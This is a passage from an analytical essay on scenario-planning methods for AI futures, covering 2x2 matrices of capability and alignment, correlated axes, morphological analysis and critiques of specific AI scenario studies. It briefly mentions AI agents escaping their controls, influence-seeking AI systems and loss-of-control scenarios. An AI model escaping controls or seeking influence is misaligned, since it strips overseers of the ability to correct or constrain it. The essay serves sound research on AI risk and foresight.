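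Solving alignment matters much more if AI becomes superhuman than if capability stalls, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that if capability stalls, the chance of permanently losing control is 1% with alignment unsolved and zero with it solved, and that if AI becomes superhuman, the chances are 40% and 2%. Solving alignment then lowers the risk by 1 percentage point in the top row of the matrix and by 38 points in the bottom row.

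The top boxes do not merge completely. Snyder's Hugging Face example shows that agents at the 2026 level can already do real damage when they escape their controls, and a plateau could settle well above that level. People might also hand important decisions to mediocre systems because they are cheap. A plateau also does not make AI safe in general. GO-Science's Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn, but malicious use is widespread because powerful models are openly available and attackers generally outpace defenders. Solving alignment would not necessarily help there, since a model that reliably follows instructions would also follow those of criminals.

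The group could fix the matrix by turning it into a tree, asking about capability first and about alignment only if capability becomes superhuman. That gives three scenarios, with the plateau kept separate much as Aaronson and Barak separate AI-Fizzle. The group could then add a fourth by splitting the scenario where superhuman AI is aligned, according to whether the AI does what humanity wants or what a few executives want. Most people would care far more about that difference than about how often a plateaued AI makes small mistakes, such as deleting the wrong email.

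"Solved" also means something different in each row. Alignment methods that work when people can check a system's output may fail when they can't, so alignment might count as solved on the plateau with techniques that would be useless in the row below.

### When two variables move together

The scenarios in the top row would be nearly the same even if capability and alignment were independent, because the similarity comes from the effects of the two variables. Dependence between them causes a separate problem by making some combinations rare.

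If two variables each have an even chance of being high or low, and they are independent, each of the four boxes has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If they are correlated, the probabilities depend on the correlation *r*, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when the two tend to take the same value. The two boxes where the values match then have a probability of (1 + *r*)/4 each, and the two where they differ have (1 − *r*)/4 each.

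| Correlation | Both high | Only A high | Only B high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% |

At a correlation of 0.8, learning that A is high should raise the probability that B is high from 50% to 90%. The second axis adds little, and a team that writes four scenarios of equal length devotes half its effort to two with a combined probability of 10%. That may still be worthwhile if one of the unlikely scenarios is a catastrophe, but the team should know it is making this choice. Most planners don't attach probabilities to their scenarios, so they never see these figures. They can still check for dependence by asking each participant whether learning the value of one variable would change their mind about the other.

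Sometimes two variables move together because they are nearly the same. Serious Insights' *Scenario Planning How to Test Scenarios* describes a project for the University System of Georgia whose uncertainties included whether learning materials would be closed or open-source, whether teaching would follow a timetable or be available when needed, and whether students would earn degrees or build portfolios. These belong to different categories, but each was roughly about how traditional universities would remain. Using any two of them as axes would have made several of the resulting scenarios similar.

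In other cases one variable influences the other. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), an analysis of the AI market and its consequences for Europe, bases its scenarios on how much capital a company needs to compete and whether AI models become a commodity that buyers can swap for one another. When capital requirements are low and models become a commodity, the result is Generic AI, in which many companies catch up with the leaders and models resemble medicines after their patents expire. Big AI combines high capital requirements with models that are not interchangeable. Each generation needs more computing power, data and money than the last, and only the largest technology companies can keep up.

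These two worlds are probably more likely than the others, because cheap entry attracts competitors and competition tends to make products interchangeable. But Gahntz also explains how the other two could arise. In Brent Crude AI, models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil, but only giants can afford to produce them. In Specialized Frontiers, entry is cheap and companies spread out into separate niches. These two boxes may be the most useful in the matrix, because a reader could easily assume that cheap entry and interchangeable products always go together. A correlation between two variables is therefore a reason to ask how the mismatched combinations could arise, and to drop the pair only if nobody has a good answer.

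People disagree even about whether capability and alignment are positively or negatively correlated. More capable AI could do much of the research needed to align its successors, so the two would rise together. But a race towards superhuman systems could leave too little time for that research. The two sides will disagree about which boxes of the matrix deserve attention, and they can't settle it using the empty matrix.

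GO-Science makes a similar assumption in its scenarios, that higher capability generally leads to higher adoption. It acknowledges that restricted access, regulation or culture could keep adoption low even if AI becomes very capable, but a group that wanted to study that possibility would have to add a scenario for it.

### Causes, outcomes and values

*AI will Transform the Future* (Ingram, 2026) offers risk managers four scenarios driven mainly by AI's effect on overall employment in the next five to ten years. For anyone who wants to know what AI will do to jobs, these scenarios start from the outcome instead of its causes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with three paths of AI capability and uses an economic model to calculate growth, wages and unemployment in the United States. On the modest path, AI raises unemployment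 by 0.1 percentage points by 2030. On the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Ingram thus assumes roughly what Korinek and colleagues calculate. That can be reasonable for an insurer, which may want to know how mass unemployment would affect its customers and investments. The drawback is that an outcome can have several causes. Unemployment could rise because AI does people's work better than they do, or because an AI investment bubble has burst and companies have stopped hiring. Both scenarios sit at the same point on an employment axis, although the economy is booming in the first and shrinking in the second.

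The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) avoids this by crossing the pace of AI progress with the skills of the workforce, so that job losses are an outcome of the scenarios. In Stalled Progress, for example, AI improves steadily but workers lack critical skills, so companies automate to make up for scarce talent, mostly routine jobs disappear, and skilled trades become more valuable. The Forum's *Four Futures for the New Economy* (2025), which covers the wider economy, uses geopolitical stability and technology adoption instead. The pairs differ because the Forum was asking a different question in each report.

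Value-laden axes are a more serious departure from causes. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, built four scenarios around how far global AI governance prioritises safety and responsibility, and how far it prioritises inclusion and access. Hardly anyone opposes either aim, so the choice of axes fixed the scenarios' ranking before anyone wrote them. The scenario with both is the ideal, in which trustworthy AI benefits everyone, and the one with neither is the worst case. In the other two, which the OECD calls suboptimal, the world achieves one aim at the expense of the other.

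Gahntz's axes do not determine which scenario is best. Generic AI looks good for customers and bad for the investors who funded the expensive models, and people can reasonably disagree about whether cheap, powerful models for everyone would be good for security. To tell the two kinds of axes apart, one can show people the empty matrix and ask which box they would like to live in. If they all choose the same box, the axes are a statement of values.

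Readers can't learn much from such a matrix about how the values interact. In GO-Science's Open Frontier, wide access to AI creates broad economic opportunity but also makes malicious use widespread, so inclusion undermines safety. The OECD's suboptimal boxes allow for this kind of trade-off, but its ideal box combines both aims, and the axes don't show how a government could achieve both.

The OECD's axes also describe something its own members partly control. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, explain that in the basic form of the group-discussion method, the organisation doing the exercise is not an actor in its scenarios, because it needs to find out how it would fare in conditions it did not choose. GO-Science likewise leaves out any intervention by the British government, so that officials can test their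 policies against each scenario. Testing governance in a scenario that already includes good governance is circular.

The OECD describes the matrix as a guide rather than a limit, and discusses further themes in every scenario, including competition between companies and shifts in global power. Its scenarios are best read as normative. Cascio's matrix of who can say no is also normative, though less strongly, since two yeses are plainly better than two noes.

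### Grid or frames

How strictly a pair of axes must pass these tests depends on the matrix's purpose. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) argue in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* that the method is less simple than it looks, because planners interpret it in significantly different ways even within a single school. They contrast two interpretations, a grid and a set of frames, each with advantages and drawbacks.

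One natural way to read a scenario grid is as a map. Each axis is a scale, every future has a position, and the scenarios describe the four regions. This makes the grid easy to check, because an outsider can see whether the regions overlap, place a new event, and say which way the world has moved since last year. But this reading needs variables that people can measure and that don't move together, so regions that merge and variables that are strongly correlated are defects. It also exaggerates differences near the middle, where two almost identical worlds on either side of a line may get different names and stories.

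Frames are closer to points of view. Here the axes help the group find four sufficiently different ways to understand a situation, and the group may forget the axes once it has the stories. The OECD's *The Oxford Scenario Planning Approach for Public Policy* (2024), which announces a talk by Ramirez, describes this kind of work as strategic reframing. People immerse themselves in futures that challenge their deepest assumptions, seen from the position of one particular user. Correlation between the axes does much less harm here, because a scenario can be a useful challenge even if it is less likely than the others. But frames are hard to check from outside. Nobody can show that four points of view are enough, and a set that challenged one ministry may be banal to another.

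The box in which capability stalls and alignment remains unsolved nearly duplicates its neighbour on a grid. As a frame, it could be the most valuable of the four scenarios for a bank that has replaced half its staff in the belief that AI will soon become reliable, because in that scenario the bank would have to live with software that never does.

Planners run into trouble when they switch between the readings without noticing. They may defend correlated axes by saying that the scenarios only have to provoke thought, and then claim that the four boxes cover every possible future. Only a grid with good enough axes can support that claim.

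There is some evidence that this confusion is common. *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (2006) observed professional futurists and found that they used the axes in three different ways, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" and a "foundation". A backbone is permanent and a scaffold is temporary, so people who think they are using the same tool may disagree about how much the finished scenarios depend on it. The study also found that the axes did not align differing perspectives, although their advocates often suggest that they do.

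### Why planners still use two axes

The strongest practical argument for two axes is that people can remember them. Wright and colleagues point out that people can keep only a limited number of concepts in mind at once and have difficulty working out unaided how a large number of driving forces might interact. *Deepening Futures with System Structure* (2016) attributes the popularity of four-scenario sets to the "cognitive scaffolding" that two axes provide. Shell believed for many years that more than two scenarios were too confusing, but a set of only two may oversimplify. Some analysts have produced sets of eight or sixteen, but these stop being useful when executives discuss strategy.

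The method is also quick. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* lists speed, flexibility and the diversity of the group among the method's hallmarks, and recommends it for testing medium- and long-term policies. It goes too far in saying that the matrix ensures a policy is robust across a range of environments, since a policy can do well in all four quadrants and still fail because of something neither axis measures. O'Reilly's *Scenario Planning for AI and the Jobless Future* argues more modestly that a company can plan without waiting to learn whether AI causes mass unemployment, which can't be known yet and for which there is evidence on both sides. The company can cross two uncertainties and look for a strategy that improves its odds in every quadrant.

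Perhaps the greatest benefit of allowing only two variables is that people have to argue about which matter most. In a group that may list twenty uncertainties, an economist has to explain why wages matter more than cyberattacks, and a security researcher has to explain the opposite. Each may discover that the other has a different picture of how AI leads to harm. Without the limit, the group would list both and never have the conversation. A group can learn a lot from an argument it doesn't resolve, so this benefit is consistent with the finding that axes don't align people's perspectives. However, most of the support for these benefits comes from people who run scenario projects, and Wright and colleagues warn that anecdotes of success are not enough to show that a method works in general.

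FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* rightly notes that the technique tends to produce "exaggerated versions of the present", because people usually build an axis by taking something they can already see and extending it in both directions. This may do little harm in a ten-year study of the job market, but it seriously limits a study that covers a century. A planner working from today's news wouldn't draw up a scale with the merging of humans and machines, or an AI with moral claims of its own, at its far end.

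The systems theorist C. West Churchman, whom Wright and colleagues cite on "wicked" problems, made a harsher criticism. Such problems are confusing, badly defined and full of conflicting values, and Churchman held that it is morally wrong to tame part of one and leave the rest. Taken literally, this would condemn almost any analysis, since all of them leave something out. It applies more fairly to people who present the part as the whole, for example by publishing a matrix of capability and alignment as *the* four futures of humanity when it leaves out who owns the machines.

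Planners usually reply that they put the other variables into the narratives. The UNDP tells its teams to include further drivers in each narrative, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used more factors than the two headline variables of its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. This makes the scenarios richer, but a variable that appears only in the narrative usually has one value in each box. If the narrative about superhuman, aligned AI has a single company in charge, the reader doesn't learn how that world would differ with ten companies in charge.

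## Using more than two variables

Morphological analysis tries every value of each variable instead of leaving most variables to the narrative. A group lists the variables it considers important, gives each a few possible values, forms every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. The Swiss-American astronomer Fritz Zwicky proposed the general method and used it on problems from astronomy to technological forecasting. Ritchey (2022) notes in *General Morphological Analysis* that a two-way table is a very small version of the method.

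Suppose the group that crossed capability with alignment adds a third variable, whether one company or many build the most advanced AI. Its four scenarios become eight. Each further yes-or-no variable doubles the number, so ten variables give 1,024. That is too many to read, so the method is useful only if the group can discard most of them for good reasons.

*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) sets out the standard way to rule out impossible combinations of values, which is to examine the values in pairs. For each pair, the group asks whether the two values could exist together, regardless of which causes the other. If they can't, the group discards every combination that contains both. This saves a lot of work, because six variables with four values each form 4,096 combinations but only 240 pairs.

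A pair can fail for three reasons. Its two parts can contradict each other. Planners of Sweden's bomb shelters found that they couldn't build only in the largest cities and also give everyone a shelter of the same quality. A pair can also conflict with what people know about the world, as a strategy of preventing earthquakes would. Or it can be something the group thinks nobody should do. Swedish fire chiefs ruled out giving rescue services expensive equipment without the training to use it. Ritchey wants groups to record which reason applies, so that nobody mistakes a preference for a fact. Usually 1 to 10% of the combinations survive, but more do in studies of the distant future, because people can confidently rule out very little about it.

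Johansen, in *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis*, describes threats to Norway by their actor, goal, method and means, and sorts the consistent combinations into six classes, including strategic attack, terrorism and crime. Johansen prefers this method to building scenarios from chains of causes, because wars can start through accidents and misperceptions that no sensible chain would include. The drawback is that someone still has to explain how the world would arrive at a given combination.

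### Fourteen dimensions and a survey

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022), a study conducted at the US National Intelligence University, applies the method to advanced AI using 14 variables, called dimensions. Six describe the technology, including how capable it becomes, how suddenly, and how widely it spreads. Three describe the setting and the main dangers. Five concern control, including who builds the first advanced system, in which region, and under what international rules. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. For race dynamics, these are cooperation, national isolation, monopolisation by technology companies, and an arms race.

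The study reports 47 conditions and 15,116,544 combinations, but its appendix lists only 46 conditions, with four in each of four dimensions and three in each of the other ten. The number of combinations is correct for those 46 (4⁴ × 3¹⁰), so only the count of conditions is wrong, and nothing important depends on it.

Kilian and colleagues then asked people to rate how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. They had contacted AI companies with safety teams (including DeepMind and OpenAI), university groups, machine learning researchers, and risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and recruited through AI alignment forums and conferences on existential risk. Respondents who rated their own expertise as basic gave widely scattered answers, while those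 who rated it as intermediate or expert stayed closer to the middle. Much of the sample already worked on AI risk or followed it closely, so the ratings are better evidence of what that community thought in 2022 than of what AI researchers in general thought.

| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, from human level to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days | 0.45 | 0.88 |
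| AI arms race between countries | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AI systems that seek influence and resources | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Human-level AI in under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| A single general AI that can improve itself | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| An ecology of many interacting AI systems | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Strong international governance | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Respondents gave the highest likelihood, 0.78, to the United States or Europe developing advanced AI first. They also thought an ecology of many systems was more likely than a single general AI and would have much less impact. In Takahashi's terms, they expected something closer to the ecosystem than to the singleton. They rated the impact of strong governance as low, even though a treaty with inspections would change a lot, evidently because they took "impact" to mean harm.

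The ratings for timing are the most outdated. Respondents considered human-level AI most likely in 20 to 40 years (0.66), or roughly 2042 to 2062, and gave almost the same rating to less than 20 years (0.42) and more than 40 (0.43). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026, the central estimates from prediction markets and models based on computing power had moved into the 2030s.

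### From pairs to four scenarios

The next step should have been the consistency check. Kilian and colleagues say that they removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, such as a condition paired with itself, and kept 1,120. But 46 conditions form only 981 pairs across different dimensions. The survey also asked about three ways a superintelligence might emerge, and counting these as a fifteenth dimension gives 1,119 pairs, so they may well account for the difference. Either way, no pairs were missing, which suggests that the check removed nothing of substance. The model would apparently have kept the pairing of a transition lasting decades with human-level AI in under 20 years.

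Each surviving pair then received the average of its two conditions' likelihood ratings. A self-improving general AI is rated 0.51 and a takeoff driven by competition 0.55, so the pair gets 0.53. If the ratings were probabilities, the pair's probability would have to be between 0.06 and 0.51, because two things can't both happen more often than one of them does. It would be 0.28 if the two were independent. The three ratings for timing also add up to 151%, although human-level AI can arrive only once. Respondents were following the survey's instructions to rate each condition separately on a scale. But the study often reports the scores as percentages, which will mislead a reader who takes them for probabilities.

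The study also found two large groups of conditions whose ratings rose and fell together. One contains fast takeoff, an arms race, weak governance, influence-seeking AI and arrival within 20 years. The other contains cooperation, strong governance, decentralised AI and arrival after more than 40 years. Although the method is supposed to escape the simplicity of two axes, much of the variation among its 14 dimensions seems to come down to a single contrast between a fast, dangerous future and a slow, well-governed one. This pattern may reflect people's attitudes more than facts about AI, because a pessimist will rate every gloomy condition highly, making those conditions appear to belong together. The reported correlation of 0.993 between race dynamics and the type of organisation that develops AI is too high to be believable as a fact about the world.

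Finally, a clustering algorithm called k-means sorted the pairs. It starts with a set of centres, one for each cluster, assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until little changes. The user chooses the number of clusters, and Kilian and colleagues ended up with four, the same number a 2x2 matrix would have given them.

| Scenario | What happens | When advanced AI arrives |
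|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, AI stays weak and widely available, and cyberattacks are the main danger | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | A few technology giants grow more powerful than states, and institutions can't keep up | 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | General intelligence emerges from communication among many connected systems | 2042 to 2062 |
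| Emergence | A secret, centralised programme outside the West produces a fast takeoff during an arms race | Before 2042 |

Emergence received the highest impact rating and was judged somewhat unlikely. The four stories differ in interesting ways, and a group choosing two axes could easily have missed Shadow Intelligent Networks. But k-means groups conditions with similar scores, whether or not they make sense together. In Accelerating Change, progress comes from giving AI a real or simulated body, and safety standards improve despite fierce rivalry. Kilian and colleagues call such features "less intuitive" and welcome the novelty. A more sceptical reader could say that nobody has yet explained why these features would occur together.

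They also say that the four scenarios "span the universe of plausible futures". Four scenarios can include each of the 46 conditions at least once, because no dimension has more than four, but they can't include every pair of conditions. A scenario with one condition from each dimension contains 91 pairs, so four scenarios contain at most 364 of the 981 possible pairs. Fast takeoff, for example, occurs only in Emergence, where it comes with an arms race, so a government can't use the scenarios to test whether international cooperation would help in a fast takeoff.

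### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations built the scenarios in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) without a survey. Its team started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI, although its account lists only 22. The team then dropped those it considered too far up the chain of causes, such as public backlash and a Chinese move against Taiwan, or too far down it, such as job losses.

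Nine parameters remained, all true-or-false statements. The two about capability are that AI agents can reliably do routine office tasks and that AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. The two about safety are that guardrails prevent misuse on a very large scale and that a known method keeps AI aligned even when humans can no longer judge its work. The three about competition are that the US lead over China is under a year, that one developer is at least a year ahead of all others, and that anyone can download a very powerful model (an "open-weight" model). The two about politics are that the US and China have launched huge projects to beat each other to a decisive advantage in AI, and that at least 20 countries, including both of them, have signed a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI.

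Nine such parameters form 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and published four exclusions.

| Combination removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI research, and alignment unsolved | Misalignment matters less when AI is less capable |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead, without an international agreement | The first two can't both be true without the agreement |
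| Powerful open-weight models, and inadequate guardrails | The team wanted to concentrate on misuse |
| An escalating US-China race, without automated AI research | Governments would not escalate without very rapid gains |

Applying these exclusions strictly leaves 210 of the original 512 combinations, or 41%. None of the exclusions involves the parameter on office tasks, so both its values remain possible. The three parameters in the front-runner exclusion have seven of their eight combinations left, and the two on open-weight models and guardrails have three of four. Automated research, alignment and the US-China race have five of eight left, including all four with automated research and one without it. Multiplying 2 × 7 × 3 × 5 gives the total of 210.

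That is a large share by Ritchey's standard, though not an unusual one for a study of the future. Most of the work of narrowing the combinations therefore remained after the published rules had been applied. The team reduced these to about ten archetypes by discussing which differences mattered enough for a separate story. It says it had no fixed number in mind, but also that it expected about ten and wanted no more than ten. To its credit, the centre presents this as a record of how it combined structured tools with judgement, and does not claim that another team could reach the same result by following the same steps.

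### Errors in the exclusions

The exclusion on open-weight models appears to be coded backwards. In the text, the team says it left out worlds where powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. Guardrails have the value 1 when they are good enough to prevent such misuse, so the team should have removed combinations with open-weight models = 1 and guardrails = 1. It removed those with guardrails = 0 instead, which are the cases of misuse it wanted to study. Both versions leave 210 combinations, so the mistake can't be detected from the count, but the remaining combinations differ. The published code excludes one of the centre's own endings, in which a research collective breaks the safeguards on a downloadable model and hackers then use the unprotected versions for a wave of automated attacks.

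Changing the 0 to a 1 would not completely solve the problem, because the centre defines the guardrails parameter by the protections in closed models and biological design tools. A world can have excellent guardrails on its closed models and still suffer mass misuse of open ones, and none of the nine parameters would reflect that misuse.

The front-runner exclusion has a similar slip. The list of parameters defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, while the explanation of the exclusion defines it as at least a year. Only the first definition produces a conflict, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China, so the lead isn't narrow. The conflict disappears once there is an agreement because an international consortium could then be the front-runner, with American and Chinese companies close together behind it. But a Chinese company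 could also be a year ahead. America would then have no lead, which counts as less than a year, so the combination would be possible.

Removing the combination of unsolved alignment and no automated research creates a different problem. Taken literally, it means that somebody has solved alignment whenever AI fails to speed up research, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI is needed to help solve it. The team's reason is that alignment makes little difference in worlds without automated research, but that justifies merging the solved and unsolved cases rather than deleting one. Ritchey handles a related problem by giving a variable an extra value such as "not relevant". The centre's final scenarios suggest that it intended to merge the cases, because two of them seem to have neither automated research nor a solution to alignment.

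The exclusion on the US-China race shows the problem with undated parameters. In the centre's own arms-race story, both governments launch their projects in 2026, after an American model proves very good at hacking, but AI agents dramatically accelerate research only from late 2027. For more than a year, the world is therefore probably in a state that the exclusion rules out as unrealistic. By the end, both parameters are true, so the rule works for a world's final state but not for its history.

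### Five scenarios and two axes

After the team had finished with the combinations, about 20 experts, none of them chosen from the AI industry, commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but reviewers argued that rival powers might settle into a long and wary standoff, so the team wrote both endings. It revised another scenario after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive models. The final set had five scenarios with two endings each.

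| Scenario | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter: AI becomes a cheap, useful and ordinary tool | Decentralised Mayhem: open models fuel a wave of cybercrime |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy: AI agents bring growth, and customers can still switch suppliers | Silicon Blackmail: a few firms can defy governments |
| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia: a treaty allows only licensed firms to build the most advanced AI | Unstable Pause: a US-China agreement starts to give way |
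| Arms Race | Hot War: China invades Taiwan and the United States fights back | Multipolar World: rival blocs hold each other in check |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution | Loss of Control |

The centre's website, *The future of AI*, presents the five scenarios as "based on two key variables", the speed of AI progress and the concentration of its development. In an ordinary 2x2 matrix, the axes generate the scenarios, but here someone added them to a finished set. Neither variable is among the nine parameters, and a matrix with four boxes can't give each of the five scenarios its own. Özcan and colleagues more accurately describe the axes as a way to understand the main differences between scenarios, and add that the two dimensions are "not precisely defined". The axes help readers find a scenario but don't show that the set is complete.

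Nine variables form 36 pairs, so the team could have built 36 different two-by-two matrices from its parameters. Each box would have held 2⁷, or 128, combinations of the other seven variables. If the axes were automated research and open-weight models, for example, one box would contain worlds with and without a treaty, with and without an arms race, and with aligned and misaligned AI. A four-scenario set describes only one of the 128 worlds in each box, usually without listing the others.

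Applying the four exclusions as published would make the boxes of that matrix very unequal. There would be 112 combinations with automated research and no powerful open-weight models, 56 with both, 28 with neither, and 14 with open-weight models alone. Automated research occurs in 168 of the 210 remaining combinations, or 80%, compared with half of the original 512. The share rose because the team found many of the slower worlds irrelevant or implausible, and a different list of parameters would have given a different figure, so the 80% is not an estimate of how likely automated research is. The centre considered attaching likelihoods to its scenarios and decided against it.

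### Coverage and judgement

The extra variables are useful because a matrix of capability and alignment cannot represent a treaty, an arms race or a downloadable model, and these drive three of the centre's five scenarios. In Decentralised Mayhem, as in GO-Science's Open Frontier, AI is also unsafe despite slow progress.

Another advantage is that outsiders can check the work. A reader can find the reversed code in the centre's exclusions in an afternoon because the centre published its parameters, rules and reasons. A team that picks two axes by instinct leaves no comparable record to check. Checking matters because a single mistaken exclusion can remove many possible futures. Ruling out one pair of values removes 128 of the centre's 512 combinations. In Kilian and colleagues' larger set, ruling out one pair from two dimensions with three conditions each would remove almost 1.7 million.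 Ritchey warns that beginners find incompatibilities everywhere, often because they mistake an indirect link between two variables for a direct one, and so eliminate futures that are possible.

Checking only pairs can also leave in combinations that should be removed. A clear front-runner is compatible with a narrow American lead, and each is compatible with the absence of a treaty, but all three cannot hold together if no Chinese company is ahead. The centre found this conflict because its team also examined some groups of three.

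Doing that systematically takes a long time. At one minute each, Kilian and colleagues' 981 pairs would take about two working days, their 12,856 groups of three more than five weeks, and all 15 million combinations almost 29 years without a break. The centre's nine parameters form 672 groups of three but only 512 complete combinations, so the team could have checked every combination in less time than every group of three. With so few variables, there is little reason to rely on pairs.

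Other methods use more information about each pair. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario planning, discusses morphological analysis alongside cross-impact balances, in which analysts score how strongly each value promotes or hinders every other. They add up the scores and keep a combination only if every variable has the value that the rest of the combination favours most. Several weak influences can therefore rule out a future that no single pair would. But the analysts have to supply many more numbers, each of which is a judgement.

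Averaging experts' judgements also hides disagreement. If half the respondents rate fast takeoff at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had been unsure. This is a realistic worry, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Kilian and colleagues show how answers varied with expertise, but they build their scenarios from the averages. They could instead have compared scenarios built from the ratings of people who expect a fast takeoff with scenarios built from the ratings of people who don't.

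Some researchers now use AI to supply the judgements. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) describes a language model that plays five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts debate the variables and fill in the whole cross-impact matrix. Large matrices take much less work this way, but the five experts may all share the model's mistakes. The paper suggests using a different model for each expert, which would help only to the extent that the models had learnt different things.

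Even a team with perfect judgements would have to choose a few combinations to turn into stories. Six well-chosen combinations of nine yes-or-no variables are enough to put at least one world in every box of all 36 possible two-variable matrices, if no combinations are excluded. Neither AI study used this simple method, although the centre wrote ten endings, which would have been enough. The method would not have guaranteed good stories, but readers could have picked any two variables and found an example of each combination of their values.

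## Possible, plausible and probable futures

The Centre for Future Generations discarded combinations it found implausible. Scenario writers use that word regularly but seldom define it. A future can be possible without being plausible, and plausible without being probable, though people often treat the three terms as interchangeable.

A future is possible if nothing people know rules it out. The climate scientist Curry (2010) describes a procedure that fits this definition, called modal falsification. Analysts think up as many futures as they can, by any method, and then discard those that conflict with background knowledge. Everything left counts as possible, however strange, and anyone who wants to remove a scenario has to show that it conflicts with that knowledge.

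A plausible future must be coherent and able to come about by known mechanisms. This is a higher standard than possibility, so anyone who wants to include such a future has to show that it qualifies.

Probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly someone expects an event, given the evidence. The probabilities of the futures in a partition must add up to 1, because exactly one of them will happen. A future is probable if its probability is above one half, so at most one future in a partition can be probable, and often none is.

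Suppose a superintelligence discovers an unknown physical effect and uses it to control machines that have no network connection. This is possible, because nobody can show that physics is complete, but it isn't plausible, because there is no known mechanism for it. Now suppose that the United States, China and 18 other countries sign a binding treaty by the end of 2028 that limits the most powerful AI. This is plausible, because governments have already restricted nuclear tests and chemical weapons by treaty. Someone can find every step towards such a treaty plausible and still consider it improbable, giving it, for example, a 5% chance.

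A future can be probable without being plausible. Some event missing from every current scenario will very likely have a large effect on how people live with AI by 2060, but nobody can describe a path to it because nobody knows what it is.

The difference between possible and plausible matters most for worst cases. Curry found it unclear how climate researchers had chosen the highest scenario in a new set of emissions scenarios, which corresponded to a concentration of 1,370 parts per million. They seemed to have chosen it for its plausibility, when they could have looked for the highest emissions that were barely feasible. Choosing a worst case for its plausibility may exclude worse ones that nobody has ruled out.

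### Three accounts of plausibility

Scenario writers may call a story plausible because its parts fit together, because a known chain of causes leads to it, or because a relevant group of people accepts it. The Centre for Future Generations used all three standards. It checked its combinations for consistency and for causes, then asked outside experts whether its drafts were plausible. It conceded that judgements of plausibility vary between people.

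These accounts disagree about futures that people dismissed but that later happened. In 1920 a *New York Times* editorial declared spaceflight impossible, arguing that a rocket in a vacuum would have nothing to push against. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, blame a failure to imagine expelled propellant. A rocket moves forward by throwing its exhaust backwards, which requires no air. The newspaper printed a retraction in 1969, while astronauts were on their way to the moon.

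Coherence excludes very little. Spaceflight was coherent in 1920, but so was H. G. Wells's novel *The First Men in the Moon*, whose travellers coat their vessel with a substance that blocks gravity.

The two cases do differ in whether a causal path was known. Robert Goddard, the physicist the editorial mocked, had already fired rockets in a vacuum and measured their thrust, whereas nobody had a substance that blocked gravity. But the editorial writer evidently didn't know about or understand this path, so anyone who uses this account has to specify who must know it.

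A future can be possible even though nobody yet knows the mechanism that would produce it. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Chemists and physicists did not discover that uranium nuclei can split until the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later. A planner in 1933 who admitted only known mechanisms would have excluded nuclear power, even after consulting Rutherford. The same rule seriously limits scenarios about superintelligence, since an AI that outperformed every scientist would presumably find mechanisms that are unknown today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that known physical laws would still bind it, and that its inventions may therefore look familiar. Those laws would limit what it could do with energy, for instance, but nuclear power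 also obeyed the laws known in 1933, and Rutherford still dismissed it.

Driverless cars are a good test of judging a future by whether a group accepts it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in 2023 that nobody was better placed to predict the cars' success than the companies and investors who had spent about $100 billion on them over a decade, and that many of these had given up. Uber left the field in 2020 and Lyft in 2021, and Argo AI closed in 2022. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that AI drivers might not match human quality and cost even by 2043. Yet by 2025 Waymo's driverless cars were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week. The investors who left were a poor guide to the technology's prospects, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had doubted it without calling it impossible, and the number of rides does not show whether AI drivers match human cost.

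The industry had earlier made the opposite mistake. Of 31 predictions about self-driving cars that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected, many from car and technology executives, 27 had already proved too optimistic. A group's acceptance of a scenario mainly shows what the group believes, but it still matters in practice because a scenario that every minister dismisses is unlikely to change any policy.

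A causal path is the most useful standard of the three, provided the writer marks any step that nobody yet knows how to take. A planner in 1933 could have marked "somebody finds a self-sustaining nuclear reaction" as such a step, and readers would have known which discovery to watch for.

### Why longer stories are less likely

Each step in a causal path is also something that might not happen. The conjunction rule states that the probability of A and B both happening is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A:

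P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

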